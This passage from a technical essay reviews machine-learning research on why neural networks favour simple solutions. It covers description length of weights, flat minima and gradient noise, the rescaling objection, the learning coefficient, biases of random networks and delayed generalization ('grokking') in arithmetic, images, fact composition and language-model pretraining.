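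When the prior has standard deviation s = 1, shrinking the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 shortens the description by 0.12 nats, while loosening the weight's precision from 0.1 to 0.5 shortens it by 1.49 nats. Precision matters far more than norm here only because both weights are small compared with the width of the prior. With s = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 is five standard deviations from zero. Shrinking it to 0.1 then shortens the description by 12 nats, and loosening its precision makes the description longer.

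Hinton and van Camp let training adjust the prior, so they didn't have to guess its width. With the fitted width, s² = w² + σ², a weight's description length becomes ½ ln(1 + w²/σ²). This depends only on the size of the weight relative to its tolerance, so making the weight five times smaller shortens the description by the same amount as making the tolerance five times larger.

In the last row of the table, weight decay halves the weights of a scale-invariant layer. The curvature of the loss quadruples, so the tolerance halves too. The smaller weights therefore don't shorten the layer's description, whose length stays the same under a fitted prior and rises by 0.6 nats per weight with s = 1.

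How precisely a weight must be specified depends on the curvature h of the training loss, summed over all examples. Imprecision of size σ raises this loss by ½hσ² on average. Adding the weight's description length to this increase and minimizing the total gives σ² = 1/(h + 1/s²). A flatter loss therefore allows a larger σ, so the weight takes fewer bits to describe. With s = 1, for example, the best σ is 0.1 when the curvature is 99 and 0.5 when it is 3.

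### Flat solutions with large weights

In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) built a training method around this idea. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings with nearly the same low error. Their code describes a weight by repeatedly halving an interval of possible values, using one bit per halving, until the remaining interval fits inside the weight's tolerance. Doubling the tolerance shortens the description by one bit, regardless of the weight's size.

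In one test, networks were trained on 200 noisy examples to classify whether a point's horizontal coordinate was above zero. The noise made an error rate below 9.27% impossible. Ten ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while ten trained for flatness ended at most 0.25 points above it. The flat networks had effectively switched off all but one hidden unit, and the remaining unit had a weight of 30 or −30. Weight decay would penalize such a large weight heavily, but the weight presumably doesn't need to be precise, because a unit that switches sharply between its extreme outputs behaves much the same with a weight of 25 or 35.

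Small weights can also need long descriptions. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) compare 0.1, or 1/10, with 0.02234, which is smaller but takes more digits to write as a fraction (1,117/50,000). A network could use the extra digits to store memorized data while keeping its norm low.

To test whether this matters, Abudy and colleagues took recurrent networks that solved six formal-language tasks exactly, such as matching nested brackets, and trained them further. An evolutionary search changed only the weights and biases. With two types of brackets, the network selected by description length kept the best possible test loss, while the one selected with an L2 penalty ended 11% above it. On a tiny fragment of English, the two networks ended 0.8% and 39% above the best loss, respectively. Gradient descent with an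 L2 penalty also moved away from the exact solutions on the three tasks where the researchers could use it, ending 0.3% to 4.4% above the best loss. They tried only one penalty strength with gradient descent, and they couldn't use their description length there because it isn't differentiable. Still, the experiments show that an exact rule need not be a minimum of the penalized loss.

### How gradient noise could favor flatness

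Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) found in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* that small batches consistently led to flat minima, while large batches tended to lead to sharp minima that generalized worse. They attributed the difference to noise in the gradient.

The loss ½u²v², where u and v are weights, illustrates how this might work. It is zero along the line u = 0, which forms the floor of a valley, and v² is the curvature across the valley. On the floor the gradient is zero, so v doesn't move. But if noise keeps u fluctuating around zero with variance δ², the average loss is ½δ²v², and its gradient pushes v toward zero, where the valley is widest. This push is proportional to δ² and occurs even without weight decay.

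Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, estimated the scale of the gradient noise as the learning rate times the number of training examples, divided by the batch size. They argued that the gradient drives the weights toward deep minima while noise drives them toward broad ones, so some intermediate batch size should be best. When they trained a network without regularization on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude. With an L2 penalty, the advantage of small batches shrank considerably, which suggests that noise and weight decay have partly the same effect.

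Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, carefully tuned training runs with different batch sizes. They found that small and moderately large batches could do much better on test data than very large ones after the same number of steps, even when the very large batches reached a lower training loss. This is evidence against the objection that large batches do worse only because researchers tune them badly or train for too few steps.

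However, noise doesn't always lead to the flattest solution. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves the case of a deep linear network trained on noisy labels, where solutions with the same loss can have very different sharpness. If the label noise is equally strong in every output direction, training selects the flattest solution. In general, the sharpness of the selected solution depends on the inputs, the target function, the network's depth and how the noise is distributed over the outputs.

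### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that common measures of flatness depend on how a network represents a function as well as on the function itself. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. For example, a network with two positive weights in sequence, w₁ and w₂, has a squared-error loss of ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² for an input of 1 and a target of 1. The largest curvature at a minimum is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1), although both pairs compute the same function.

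Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the largest curvature of essentially any minimum in such networks arbitrarily high. The low-loss region around every minimum also has infinite volume, because it extends along all the rescaled copies. Neither curvature nor volume can therefore explain on its own why some solutions generalize.

The argument based on description length mostly survives the objection, because it depends on the version of a function that takes the fewest bits to send, and a sender can transmit the weights (1, 1) instead of (10, 0.1). The objection also doesn't show that training produces weights as badly balanced as (10, 0.1). In this example the largest curvature happens to equal the squared norm of the weights, so weight decay also leads toward the flattest version.

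Measured sharpness can nonetheless be misleading in practice. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams (2025) found that image classifiers often ended in sharper minima when trained with weight decay, data augmentation or even SAM, a method designed to find flat minima, and that these sharper minima could generalize better. In networks with normalization layers, some of the added sharpness under weight decay may only reflect the scale of the weights, since shrinking them raises the curvature.

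### Measures that allow for rescaling

A simple fix is to multiply the curvature for each weight by the square of that weight. In the two-weight example, the curvature for w₁ alone is w₂², so the product is w₁²w₂², which is 1 for both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). This product is closely related to the ratio w²/σ² in the formula for the number of bits needed to encode the weights with a fitted prior.

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) analyzes how a more elaborate measure behaves when whole layers or single neurons are rescaled, and *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proves that its measure doesn't change when layers are rescaled by factors that multiply to one. Invariance to rescaling alone doesn't make a measure informative. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that rescaling is only one of many ways to change a network's weights without changing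 its function.

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average test error of a network with noisy weights to its training error plus a penalty. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the penalty grows with the description length that Hinton and van Camp used for the weights, divided by the number of training examples. A sharp minimum tolerates little noise, so its weights take more bits to describe and the bound is weaker.

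Smith and Le replied to Dinh and colleagues with a related quantity, the Bayesian evidence. It combines the loss at a minimum with a penalty of about ½ ln(h/λ) for each direction of curvature h, where λ is the strength of the L2 regularization that corresponds to the prior. If rescaling multiplies h by 100, one must also multiply λ by 100 to describe the same model, so the ratio doesn't change. This argument is sound for comparing models, but it applies less directly to training, where λ usually stays the same for every weight matrix however the weights are scaled.

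### The rise and fall of complexity during grokking

DeMoss and colleagues measured how the description length of small transformers changed as they grokked arithmetic modulo 113. Compressing the raw weights with an ordinary file compressor showed almost no change, because most of the information in them was noise left over from the random start and from training. So before compressing, they replaced each weight matrix with a lower-rank approximation and rounded the numbers. They searched for the settings that gave the smallest file without changing the loss by more than a fixed tolerance. These steps made the estimates 30 to 40 times smaller.

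In networks trained with regularization, the compressed size rose as they memorized and fell as they generalized. This pattern held at several loss tolerances. Networks trained without regularization never generalized, and their compressed size stayed high. A fall in compressed size is more direct evidence of compression than a fall in weight norm, because compressed size takes the precision of the weights into account.

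The result also depends on the compression method. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding alone, they could not see the rise and fall in the networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. The fall in those networks may therefore have come mainly from a reduction in the rank of their matrices, which would fit weight decay's tendency to lower rank when a network multiplies matrices together.

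DeMoss and colleagues describe the capacity of a weight as the logarithm of its range divided by its precision. Weight decay limits the range, and noise limits the precision. They combined weight decay with random noise in the weights and a penalty on effective rank, and got smaller compressed networks than with weight decay alone. Because all three acted together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise. The noise was also added artificially rather than produced by small batches.

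Even the most compressible networks were too large for a useful guarantee of generalization, although they generalized almost perfectly. DeMoss and colleagues used a bound by Lotfi and colleagues (2024), in which the test error exceeds the training error by at most roughly √(K/2n) for a network of description length K trained on n examples. With about 2,550 examples, K would have to be below roughly 5,000 bits, or 640 bytes, for this limit to be less than 100%.

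### The learning coefficient and the compressibility of language models

Singular learning theory deals with models in which many weight settings give the same function. It measures complexity by how fast the volume of good weight settings near a solution shrinks as one demands a lower loss. If V(ε) is the volume in which the loss is within ε of the minimum, then, apart from a logarithmic factor,

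V(ε) ≈ c · ε^ℓ

where ℓ is the local learning coefficient. For a bowl in two dimensions, the area is proportional to ε, so ℓ = 1. If only one of the two weights affects the loss, the bowl becomes a valley whose width is proportional to √ε, and ℓ = ½. If the loss across that valley grows with the fourth power of the distance, ℓ = ¼. Making ε about a thousand times smaller then requires 10 extra bits in the first case, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third.

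Rescaling the weights changes c but not ℓ, which answers the objection from Dinh and colleagues. It also means that ℓ doesn't depend on ordinary differences in curvature, so a narrow bowl and a wide one have the same coefficient. In this theory, a solution is simple mainly because moving the weights in many directions doesn't affect the loss.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that a code exists whose overhead for n examples is ℓ log n to leading order. For an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, the overhead would be (d/2) log n. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can represent their true distribution exactly. Neither assumption holds for language models trained on text.

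Urdshals and colleagues then compared estimates of the coefficient with actual compression in Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose checkpoints are publicly available. For each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to a limited number of values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Checkpoints with a larger estimated coefficient needed more values. The relationship was almost exactly linear over a wide range of checkpoints, with R² of at least 0.98.

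The correlation is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because both quantities tend to rise during training. Plotting compressibility against the training step gives curves of a similar shape. The estimates may also depend somewhat on the scale of the weights, although the coefficient itself does not. Urdshals and colleagues sample weights near the trained ones, using a term that pulls the samples toward them. If the loss is quadratic, a direction of curvature h contributes ½ · h/(h + 10) to the estimate under their settings, instead of the full ½. Halving scale-invariant weights quadruples h, which would raise the estimate without changing the function the network computes.

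For most model sizes, the estimated coefficient rose smoothly between steps 2,000 and 90,000, and the models generally became harder to compress. In grokking, by contrast, complexity fell after memorization. The rise doesn't rule out a pressure to compress, since a longer description of the model is worthwhile if it saves more bits on the data than it adds. But these models showed no general phase in which they replaced what they had learned with something shorter, which is expected of models that still have a lot of text to learn from.

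### Gradient noise in single-pass training

Much of the evidence for a benefit from noise comes from networks that see the same examples many times. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared this with training on new data at every step, using two image networks and the language model GPT-2-small. Runs were compared after equal numbers of steps. Small batches eventually reached a lower test loss than large ones when the data repeated, but large batches were better throughout when the data were new. The extra noise from small batches therefore brought no benefit on new data, though each step took less compute.

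To check whether noise had led the networks to different solutions, Vyas and colleagues increased the batch size partway through training. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, sometimes shifted in time. The networks also computed similar functions once the noise was equal. Vyas and colleagues conclude that in single-pass training, noise makes a network fluctuate around the path it would follow without noise.

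More recent work suggests that noise does affect flatness in language model pretraining. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models with 93 and 170 million parameters. Early in training, the loss around the weights became flatter. Later, a model trained with batches of 0.49 million tokens was in a wider basin than one trained with batches of 7.8 million. The paper describes a trade-off in which more noise widens the basin and less noise deepens it. Its plots show how the loss changes when the weights are moved a fixed distance in a random direction, so differences in weight norm could account for some of the widening.

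The two studies are compatible, because noise can widen the basin without lowering the loss. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with small batches and enlarging them late in training to reduce the noise. Standard pretraining lowers the learning rate late in training, which has much the same effect, so any push toward flatness weakens as the weights settle into their final values.

Flatness can thus act as a separate compression pressure, because gradient noise exists without weight decay and affects the precision of weights more directly than it affects their size. In normalized networks, the effects of gradient noise and weight decay are hard to separate, since weight decay raises the effective learning rate, which increases the noise. In single-pass training, the pressure from flatness appears to be weak and to have little influence on which function a model learns, at least at the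 scale of GPT-2-small. But these comparisons used overall loss and the similarity of outputs, so they could miss an effect on the few passages that a model might memorize word for word.

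## Why random networks already favor simple functions

Flatness concerns the volume of good weight settings around one trained solution. Volume can also favor simplicity across the whole space of weights. Many weight settings compute the same function, and a simple function may have far more such settings than a complex one. If so, a network that fits its training data would usually compute a simple function, even if training picked its weights at random from all those that fit. This bias would not require a weight penalty or a shortage of parameters. It is one form of the architectural bias that Hubinger and colleagues listed among the possible sources of simplicity.

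In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) use the term parameter-function map for the rule that assigns a function to each weight setting. The probability P(f) that randomly drawn weights produce a function f measures how much of the weight space maps to f.

### Spare neurons and volume

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, attribute the differences in volume to redundancy. Take a network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 50 neurons, one output and no biases, which has 5,050 weights. Suppose a function needs only 5 of the hidden neurons. Each needs particular values for its 100 incoming weights and its outgoing weight, or 505 weights in total. The other 45 neurons only need an outgoing weight of zero, so their 4,500 incoming weights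 can take any value. In total, 550 weights need particular values. If each weight takes one of 16 values at random, P(f) is at least 16^(−550). For a function that needs 10 neurons, 1,050 weights need particular values, so P(f) is at least 16^(−1,050).

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that this probability determines how many examples are enough. Suppose one draws random networks until one of them fits N examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new examples is below ε if

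N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

where p is the probability of drawing a network that computes the true function. The search goes through roughly 1/p networks, so it amounts to choosing from a list of that length. For the function with 5 neurons, about 15,400 examples guarantee an error below 10% with 99% probability. Doubling the hidden layer to 100 neurons doubles the number of weights but raises this figure only to about 16,800, because each extra neuron adds just one weight that has to be zero.

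In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extended the argument to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. Any exact setting of such weights has probability zero, so they counted all the settings close enough to compute nearly the same function. If a network of width w and depth d explains the data, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also proved that a random network that fits data with some wrong labels can still follow the true rule on most new inputs, although this guarantee weakens as W grows.

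### Boolean functions of seven inputs

A Boolean function of seven inputs outputs 0 or 1 for each of the 128 possible input combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which can express almost all of them. They drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

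The function ranked r by frequency had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one made up about 1% of the draws. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−39), and the same one would almost never appear twice. If the observed pattern holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws can directly show only about ten. The choice of distribution for the weights made very little difference.

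The common functions were all simple. This fits a general bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest program that produces its table of answers. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. With a = 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the maximum probability by a factor of 1,024. The reasoning is that one can specify f by describing the map and adding a code of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. If the map is easy to describe, a high-probability function must have a short description.

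The evidence for the bias comes from the sampling, because the bound alone doesn't establish one. A map that gave every function the same probability would also satisfy the bound, and a simple function can have a low probability. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so Valle Pérez and colleagues measured how well a Lempel-Ziv compressor, which looks for repeated patterns, could shorten the 128 answers. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and with how often small changes to the input changed the answer.

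### Trained networks and guessed networks

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether training finds functions about as often as random sampling would. They trained a network a million times, from different random starts, to tell odd from even handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped once the network classified all of them correctly. Two trained networks counted as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, so there were about 10^30 possible functions.

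Drawing random networks until one fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes random networks with infinitely wide layers. Training and sampling mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions found by both accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples, and a few dozen functions accounted for 90% of each. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the random samples. The probabilities of finding a function by training and by sampling also correlated for other optimizers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews.

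Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, sampled finite networks by guessing their weights. They redrew every weight of a small image network, with over 10,000 parameters, uniformly between −1 and 1 until it classified all its training images correctly. This is feasible only for tiny training sets, so they used 2 to 32 images from two classes. The network could fit such a set while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, yet the guessed networks were about as accurate as those trained by gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that solutions that generalize well take up more of the weight space than those that don't. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats this as a consequence of the bias toward simple functions.

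The comparison depended on matching guessed and trained networks by training loss after rescaling their weights. In a talk about the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues noted that gradient descent would have done much better without this matching. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem. Starting weights between −1 and 1 are so large that once a network fits the data, its logits are big, its gradients are tiny, and training nearly stops.

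Peleg and Hein compared 2,000 networks of each kind, all fitted to 16 images of zeros and sevens. Guessed networks classified 82.8% of test images correctly. Gradient descent reached 83.6% from the large starting weights and 96.3% from standard ones. When it started from guessed networks that already fitted the data, it improved almost all of them.

Guessing therefore removed about two thirds of the errors that coin flips would make, and properly initialized gradient descent removed nearly four fifths of the rest. The architecture alone biases the network considerably toward good solutions, but training adds a lot to that bias, at least when examples are few. Mingard and colleagues may have found close agreement between the two methods partly because they used a much larger training set, with which both methods made few errors.

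### Weakening the bias

Those comparisons don't isolate simplicity as the reason random networks generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied the bias toward simple functions. They replaced the ReLU units with tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1. In deep tanh networks, larger random weights lead to more erratic functions, so the scale of the weights controls the strength of the bias.

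The networks had ten layers of 40 units and learned Boolean functions of seven inputs from 64 of each function's 128 outputs. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 outputs, and a learner that chose among them at random would do no better than chance on the other 64. On simple target functions, trained networks generalized well with a weight scale of 1 and much worse with a scale of 8. At both scales, they did badly on very complex targets.

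Even at a scale of 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but most random draws were still complex because there are so many more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and random draws spread fairly evenly over all levels of complexity. This was nearly the case at a scale of 1, but at 8 the probabilities fell too slowly with K to offset the growing number of functions.

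The weaker bias toward simple functions likely caused much of the drop in performance. Larger starting weights also change how a network trains, which could also have caused worse results. But Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the learned functions would be from the random draws and the data alone, and their predictions matched the main trends at both scales.

### Architectures that favor complex functions

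Not all neural networks are biased toward simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by how rapidly the output varied across the inputs, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed.

ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, at any depth and weight scale. Networks with tanh or sine units computed more complex functions as their depth or weights grew. Complexity fell with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and rose when activations were multiplied together, as they are in attention. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies, which could be trained but was practically useless.

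A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to learn the wrong rule. In one experiment, both a handwritten digit and a strip of color predicted the training labels. Networks with a strong preference relied on the color, and networks with an intermediate preference learned the digits best.

These results help separate the bias toward simple functions from weight decay. In tanh networks, decay could strengthen the bias by keeping the weights small. Plain ReLU networks have the bias at any weight scale, and layer normalization removed the effect of weight scale for every type of unit Teney and colleagues tested. Decay on the weight matrices of a language model therefore probably adds little to the bias. The gains of the normalization layers might matter more, because larger gains led to more complex output in an untrained GPT-2. However, practitioners commonly exempt the gains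 from decay.

### The effect of width and depth

A shortage of parameters doesn't seem to be why random networks favor simple functions. If it were, wider networks should compute more complex functions, but Teney and colleagues found that width had no effect. Valle Pérez and colleagues also expected P(f), the probability that a random network computes the function f, to be roughly independent of the number of parameters once a network can express all the functions. For guessed networks, Peleg and Hein found that width had little effect on the test accuracy or the probability of fitting the training data.

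Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that guessing can fail in wide models. Their task was to recover a low-rank matrix from partial measurements, using a product of random matrices. With linear or tanh units, guessing got worse as the width increased, until it was no better than chance, while gradient descent still recovered the matrix. Guessing fails in the linear case because the entries of the product become independent random numbers as the width grows, so matching some of them gives no information about the others.

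| Random networks | Effect of more width | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no training data (Teney and colleagues) | Same complexity | Same complexity |
| Tanh, no training data (Teney and colleagues) | Same complexity | Higher complexity |
| ReLU image networks that fit the data (Peleg and Hein) | About the same accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| Linear matrix products that fit the data (Alexander and colleagues) | Worse, down to chance | Better, up to perfect |

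For ReLU networks, the bias toward simple functions seems to persist as width increases, so it could still apply when parameters are plentiful. But it doesn't explain why wider networks often generalize better. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, width helped only the networks trained by gradient descent, which found solutions with larger margins.

### Short programs and smooth functions

The argument that compression leads to general algorithms, and perhaps to search, only works if "simple" means having a short program. Most of the experiments are also compatible with a preference for smooth functions, whose output rarely changes when the input changes slightly. Functions with short programs are often smooth too, as the correlations between complexity measures suggest, but the two properties don't always occur together.

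A function can have a short program even if its output changes quickly with its input, as in modular arithmetic. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add several integers and decide whether the remainder after division by M was at most M/2. The program is about equally short for M = 10, 7 and 4, but the answer alternates faster as M gets smaller. ReLU networks could fit the training data for all three values but generalized only for M = 10, while some networks that favored more complex functions learned all three. The networks that grokked modular addition had an easier way to solve their task, because their inputs were arbitrary symbols and they could learn to place the numbers on a circle.

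Random transformers also favor functions with low sensitivity, meaning that flipping a single input bit rarely changes the output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found this preference to be much stronger than in LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, functions whose sensitivity is never zero take up no volume in a transformer's weight space. One such function is FIRST, which returns the first input bit. A very short program can compute it, but flipping that bit always changes the output, so the theory predicts that transformers effectively can't learn it.

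Networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, as a computer repeats instructions, may have a closer link to short programs. *Proof idea SLT to AIT* conjectures that randomly sampling recurrent networks that fit the data is equivalent to a form of Solomonoff induction restricted to programs with limited length, running time and memory. Solomonoff induction gives each program a weight that halves with every additional bit. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a related bound on prediction error. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that for looped networks with fixed-precision weights, the smallest weight norm needed to compute a function grows like the function's Kolmogorov complexity divided by the logarithm of that complexity. This connects short programs to small norms, which weight decay favors, but a function can have a low-norm solution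 without taking up much volume in weight space.

The evidence that ordinary transformers are biased toward short programs is weaker. Teney and colleagues had untrained GPT-2 models generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, and the sequences were fairly compressible. But a sequence can compress well just because it repeats itself, and repetition is a much simpler kind of regularity than a reusable algorithm. Teney and colleagues suggest that the bias toward compressible sequences may explain why language models tend to repeat themselves.

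## Delayed generalization beyond modular arithmetic

Weight decay might lead a language model to replace stored answers with general rules even if the transformer architecture doesn't favor short programs. But the best evidence for this switch comes from small networks that see the same arithmetic examples thousands of times. Researchers have since looked for delayed generalization in images, text, factual reasoning and language model pretraining.

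### Images, film reviews and molecules

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues explained grokking by how the training and test losses depend on the norm of a network's weights. They minimized the training loss with the norm held fixed at each of many values. When data were scarce, the training loss was near zero for every norm above a certain point, but the test loss was lowest in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data without generalizing. Weight decay then shrinks the weights into the middle range in a time proportional to 1/λ, much as in Lyu and colleagues' analysis of large starting weights.

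Ordinary starting weights are usually small enough that generalization is not delayed. To produce grokking on MNIST, Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights, ninefold in their experiments on weight decay. The network quickly fitted the 1,000 images, but its accuracy on new images improved much later. When the strength of weight decay, λ, was between about 0.1 and 1, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to λ. With weaker decay, the network generalized sooner than this rule predicts.

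The effect was weaker for text. A recurrent network learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative from 1,000 examples. With starting weights six times the usual size and weight decay of λ = 1, it fitted the training reviews within 100 steps and began to generalize after about 1,000. With ordinary starting weights and no weight decay, it generalized early. Because both settings changed between the runs, the effect of weight decay can't be isolated. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) also induced grokking on reviews by adjusting starting weights and weight decay together.

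A delay can also occur without weight decay. Liu and colleagues trained a network with λ = 0 to predict a property of molecules from 200 examples. When the starting weights were three times the usual size, the test loss dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay on MNIST by scaling the network's output. Both results suggest that large starting weights may cause a delay for some reason other than the need to shrink the weight norm.

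Liu and colleagues saw no clear grokking in large language models. They suggest that arithmetic is unusual because a network with a poor representation of numbers does no better than chance on new sums, whereas a network working from raw pixels can already recognize most new digits.

### Combining two facts

Some tasks produce grokking without enlarged starting weights. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts about 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 relations to other entities, which gave 40,000 atomic facts. Two atomic facts can combine into an inferred fact. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The training set contained all the atomic facts and some of the inferred ones. The model had to answer without writing out the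 intermediate step.

With 7.2 inferred facts per atomic fact, the model fitted the training set after about 14,000 steps, but until then it got at most 9.2% of new combinations right. Approaching perfect accuracy on new combinations took about 50 times as many steps. With 18 inferred facts per atomic fact, the model got 96.7% of new combinations right before it had finished fitting the training set, so the delay nearly disappeared.

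To find out what the model had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced individual internal states with those from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. After grokking, the lower layers looked up the first fact (the wife is Michelle) and the upper layers looked up the second (Michelle's birth year). Before grokking, the middle layers already represented Michelle, but this had little effect on the answer. At that stage, the model had probably linked whole questions to stored answers.

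Wang and colleagues attribute the change to circuit efficiency. At a ratio of 7.2, a memorizing circuit has to store about 314,000 facts, counting both kinds. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each atomic fact, or 80,000. Raising the ratio increases the number of facts the memorizing circuit has to store but doesn't change the two-step circuit's maximum. Stronger weight decay also made the model generalize sooner, as the theory predicts. However, the number of stored facts is only a stand-in for each circuit's parameter norm, and Wang and colleagues did not compare the norms. A higher ratio also gives the model more examples of the rule, which could speed up learning for other reasons.

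*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes the claim that grokking replaces an old circuit with a new one. It found that, on familiar kinds of questions, transformers that reuse the same layers followed the same reasoning path before and after grokking. On this account, grokking gradually connects memorized facts to an existing structure. The two studies used different architectures, so both descriptions could be correct.

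### Why comparison generalized further than composition

Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of the atomic facts, which the model saw individually but never in combination. Even after 2 million training steps, the model could not combine them. Its two-step circuit looks up the second fact in the upper layers, which had no copy of a fact that had never served as the second step.

The model did better at comparisons, such as which of two people is older. It looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in the upper ones. It needed only one copy of each fact, so it could compare people whose ages had never appeared in a training comparison.

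These results complicate the idea that weight decay favors the shortest program. A short program would store each fact once and look it up twice, but an ordinary transformer can't do this because its layers have separate weights. Storing a second copy of the unused facts would increase the norm without lowering the training loss, so weight decay would discourage it. When Wang and colleagues made the first four layers share weights with the last four, the model slowly learned to combine the unused facts as well, which the ordinary model never did. Hubinger and colleagues had listed weight sharing as another source of pressure to compress. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) suggests that language models may struggle to combine facts they learned individually because they similarly need those facts to appear in matching queries.

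In a harder version of the comparison task, Wang and colleagues left out 2,000 attribute values, such as ages, and instead gave the model 108,000 comparisons that involved them. Each test question compared two entities whose values were both missing. The model answered 99.3% correctly, compared with a third for guessing, and had worked out most of the missing values. It had evidently compressed the many comparisons involving each entity into a single value.

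### Facts from Wikipedia

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) looked for the same effect with real-world facts. They used a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, with only about one inferred fact for every two atomic facts. A transformer trained on the original comparison questions fitted them perfectly but showed no late improvement.

They then used a language model to generate more facts and questions, some of them false. For questions about whether two places are in the same country, the training set grew from 120 facts and 60 questions to 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions. Accuracy on unfamiliar combinations was 96%, compared with 59% for a model trained without the added data. For composition, accuracy was 93% on new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations, but 7% on facts that hadn't. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast.

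Most of the training data was therefore synthetic, and the gains were modest when the facts came in full paragraphs. The added data also made the comparison set 50 times larger, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of having more data. Abramov and colleagues kept λ at 1, so the experiment provides no evidence about weight decay.

### Copying during pretraining

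Single-pass pretraining has no fixed set of examples for a model to fit before it generalizes, so researchers need another way to tell that the model has already learned its training data.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured the delay from the point where the overall training loss levels off, in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*. They gave a model with 162 million parameters 50 random sequences, followed by the beginning of one of them, and checked whether it could copy the rest. The training loss leveled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion tokens and jumped at around 15 billion.

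The scoring may exaggerate the jump. A completion was about six tokens long and counted only if the model copied all of it. If the model gets each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it copies the whole completion 26% of the time. At 95% per token, it does so 74% of the time, so a steady improvement per token can look sudden. Overall loss is also a weak sign that the model has learned to copy, because it averages over many other skills.

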